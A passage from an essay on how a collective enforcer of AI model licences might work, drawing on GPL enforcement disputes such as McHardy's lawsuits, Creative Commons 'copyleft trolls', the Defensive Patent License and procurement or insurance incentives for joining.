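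The sums were apparently large. Fudzilla's *GNU developer abandons action against Geniatech* reports claims by Geniatech, McHardy's opponent in court, that he had brought more than 38 cases, had sought a penalty of €1.8 million in one of them and had received over €2 million in total. Practical Technology reports that he threatened over 50 companies. Outsiders cannot check these figures because the settlements were private.

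The violations McHardy pursued could be real. In July 2017 he bought a Geniatech product and found neither source code nor an offer to supply it. Welte (2018), in *Report from the Geniatech vs. McHardy GPL violation court hearing*, calls this a straightforward violation. Welte did not oppose GPL lawsuits and had himself won the 2004 injunction against Sitecom. A Cologne court granted McHardy a preliminary injunction in September 2017. Geniatech's head in Europe admitted past failings but objected that the claim was too broad.

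Geniatech says it refused to sign a declaration that carried a penalty, and that it had fixed its violations before the first hearing. The case continued anyway. An enforcer that put compliance before money, as the Conservancy's principles require, would have had little reason to continue the case.

The first court confirmed the injunction, and Geniatech appealed. According to *Opposing the Monetization of Linux*, the appeal court doubted that McHardy counted as a joint author of Linux, or even of its Netfilter component. Edge (2018), in *A successful defense against a copyright troll*, reports that he withdrew his request once the judge seemed to favour Geniatech. The withdrawal spared him a written judgment that other companies could have used and left the question of authorship open.

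His fellow developers on the Netfilter team had already suspended him in 2016, after complaints from companies, and he declined to endorse the Conservancy's principles. The team sued him in 2020 and kept the lawsuit confidential until it reached a settlement, according to a 2022 update to *The Importance of Following Community-Oriented Principles in GPL Enforcement Work* (Kühn and Sandler, 2016). In the settlement, the parties promised not to enforce their rights in Netfilter's software or the Linux kernel unless a majority of the active core team agrees (netfilter project, *Translation Court Order and Settlement*, 2022). The promise also covers penalties under declarations that companies had already signed. *Netfilter project*, an LWN report, describes the agreement as legally binding.

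The Netfilter team needed almost six years to stop one of its own members. An AI licence enforcer should prevent this by having everyone who owns rights in a model promise to enforce them only through the enforcer. Netfilter's majority vote would suit the enforcer's cases poorly, because developers would be voting on lawsuits against their competitors. A published rule on when the enforcer may ask for money would be safer.

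### Copyleft trolls and the "troll for good"

Creative Commons licences, which let people share photographs and other works for free, have attracted similar claims. Versions from before 2013 end automatically if a user breaks any term, even by making a small mistake in crediting the photographer. Some photographers, and firms acting for them, search the web for these mistakes and demand hundreds or thousands of dollars. Critics call them "copyleft trolls". Many people probably pay because a lawyer would cost more.

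Courts have disagreed about what such claims are worth. In 2014 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne found that the broadcaster Deutschlandradio had broken a Creative Commons licence by cropping out a photographer's name, but it awarded no damages for the use because the photographer charged nothing for non-commercial use. A US federal appeals court was more favourable to the photographer in *Philpot v. Independent Journal Review* (2024), rejecting a website's defence that it was fair use to publish his Creative Commons concert picture without credit. US statutory damages don't depend on the normal price, so a free photograph can still lead to an expensive claim.

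Creative Commons responded with its own principles, under which enforcement should aim at compliance and should not be a business model. Version 4.0 of its licences restores a user's rights if they fix a mistake within 30 days of discovering it. Flickr, a photo-sharing site, now tells its members to give people who make honest mistakes a chance to correct them, and it can close the accounts of members who refuse. A model-sharing site could likewise close the account of a developer who used an AI licence as a trap.

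CAITE's "troll for good" is meant to use a troll's method without the profit motive. The method has advantages. If Geniatech's and the press's figures are right, McHardy pursued dozens of companies within a few years, far more than a charity with the Conservancy's budget could sue. Making violators pay also seems fairer than asking volunteers to donate. But Schmit and Wagner don't say in Undark where the host's fines would go. If the fines paid the host's salaries, the host would have the same reason as McHardy to prefer rich companies and easily proved mistakes.

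The idea is more convincing if "troll" means only an organisation that specialises in enforcement and pools many owners' rights. A host that kept no profit would be much more like the Conservancy than a patent troll, and it would need the Conservancy's kind of funding.

### Whether companies can afford to stay outside

Dues and licence fees depend on participation, and so does the enforcer's bargaining power. The web company would worry about losing access to most good image models, but not to three obscure ones. Schmit and Wagner expect participation to reinforce itself. They argue that as more developers put their models and data under CAITE's licences, companies that hold out would find it harder to survive without the shared resources.

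A commenter on Vendrov and Kozak's forum post drew the opposite conclusion from the history of the GPL. Large companies carefully avoid GPL code and write their own versions instead, and the big technology companies also have the most data and AI talent. If they built their own models, the enforcer would be left to police only the start-ups that couldn't build theirs.

The history of BusyBox supports this objection. The Conservancy sued 14 companies over it, and in 2012 a Sony engineer called for a replacement under a permissive licence, partly to avoid such lawsuits. Google later adopted one, Toybox, for its Android phones. But Android still runs on Linux, which is also under the GPL, because replacing Linux would be vastly more work. Companies seem to accept copyleft when avoiding it would take enough work.

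The post's defenders replied that safety terms would burden companies much less than the GPL does. They argued that publishing its source code might destroy a company's business, whereas most of the proposed safety clauses would add only a small overhead. They made an exception for clauses that let a third party change the terms later, since companies might fear giving up too much control. Another commenter pointed out that companies could keep all their profits as long as they followed the safety rules. The original critic partly conceded.

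Both sides could be right, depending on the numbers. A company will choose a model from the pool if

*V* − *C* > *A*

where *V* is what the best model in the pool is worth to it, *C* is the cost of keeping the terms, and *A* is what the best model outside the pool is worth. Suppose *V* is $500,000 a year and *A* is $450,000. The company will accept terms that cost less than $50,000, such as a $25,000 licence check, but not a $300,000 audit. If someone then releases an equally good model under the MIT licence, *A* rises to $500,000 and even a $1,000 check is too much.

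At present *A* is high for most companies. Ordinary open-source licences cover far more models than behavioural-use licences do, and DeepSeek released R1, a strong model, under the MIT licence. Switching models is also much easier than replacing an operating system. Schmit and Wagner's argument is therefore weak for general-purpose models. It is stronger for data that are hard to collect again, such as a large set of medical scans with expert labels. A hospital could also require researchers to sign the licence before giving them access. It might be better for an enforcer to start with a few such datasets than with thousands of replaceable models.

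### The Defensive Patent License

Software developers have tried a similar club for patents. Schultz and Urban (2012), in *Protecting Open Innovation*, proposed the Defensive Patent License for people who share their technology openly and worry about patent lawsuits. Each member offers every other member a free licence to its patents and promises not to use them to attack other members. The benefits should grow with the membership, as CAITE's would.

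Schultz and Urban said earlier promises had not been enough because companies often called their patents "defensive" without making a binding commitment, and some later sold them, or lost them in a bankruptcy, to owners who used them to attack. The licence makes the commitment binding. Changes of ownership pose the same danger for AI, since a company that buys a failed developer might not care about the use restrictions.

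But members must include all their patents, and Schultz and Urban recognised that this "all-in" requirement could discourage companies from joining. The companies with the most valuable patents have the most to give up and the least to gain. The licence came into use in 2014 and attracted only a handful of publicly known members, including the Bitcoin company Blockstream.

The Open Invention Network, which protects Linux from patent lawsuits, requires members to share only patents that cover Linux and related software. It has thousands of members, and for most of its history joining was free. IBM, Sony and other large companies paid to set it up. The comparison is imperfect because Linux was already important to many of those companies. It still suggests that an AI enforcer should let developers enrol models one at a time and should find a few large backers before it launches.

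### Outside reasons to join

Governments could favour companies with a clean record when they buy AI services. Javanshir and colleagues would bar developers that break the levy's rules from public contracts. A city council could ask suppliers for a licence certificate, though EU procurement law would require it to accept equivalent proof from other bodies, which would stop the enforcer from becoming a monopoly.

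The UK has tried this approach with computer security. Since 2014 the government has required some suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, which also gives small organisations access to limited cyber insurance if they certify all their systems. The scheme has grown, but most British businesses still don't have a certificate. Procurement rules influence companies that want government contracts, but a website that sells pictures to the public may never bid for one.

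Insurers could offer a discount to companies that pass a licence check. A 10% discount on a $40,000 premium would save $4,000, which wouldn't cover a $25,000 check, but it might persuade a company that already had other reasons to get certified. Insurers would also need evidence that certified companies cause fewer claims, and they won't have it until many companies have joined. Refusing to insure uncertified companies would be a stronger incentive, particularly now that some US insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business policies.

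Protection from lawsuits, as in Ball's framework, would probably attract more companies than either, but only a legislature can grant it.

Developers need different incentives than the companies that use their models do. The enforcer could offer small developers free licence texts, a provenance test when they suspect copying, and a lawyer to write the first letter. This would help teams like the one that told McDuff and colleagues it lacked the resources even to adapt a licence. Such teams could hardly pay $15,000 in dues, and larger developers will want to see some successful cases before they pay. The enforcer would therefore probably need a grant for its first few years, from a funder that agreed in advance to have no say in which cases the enforcer took.
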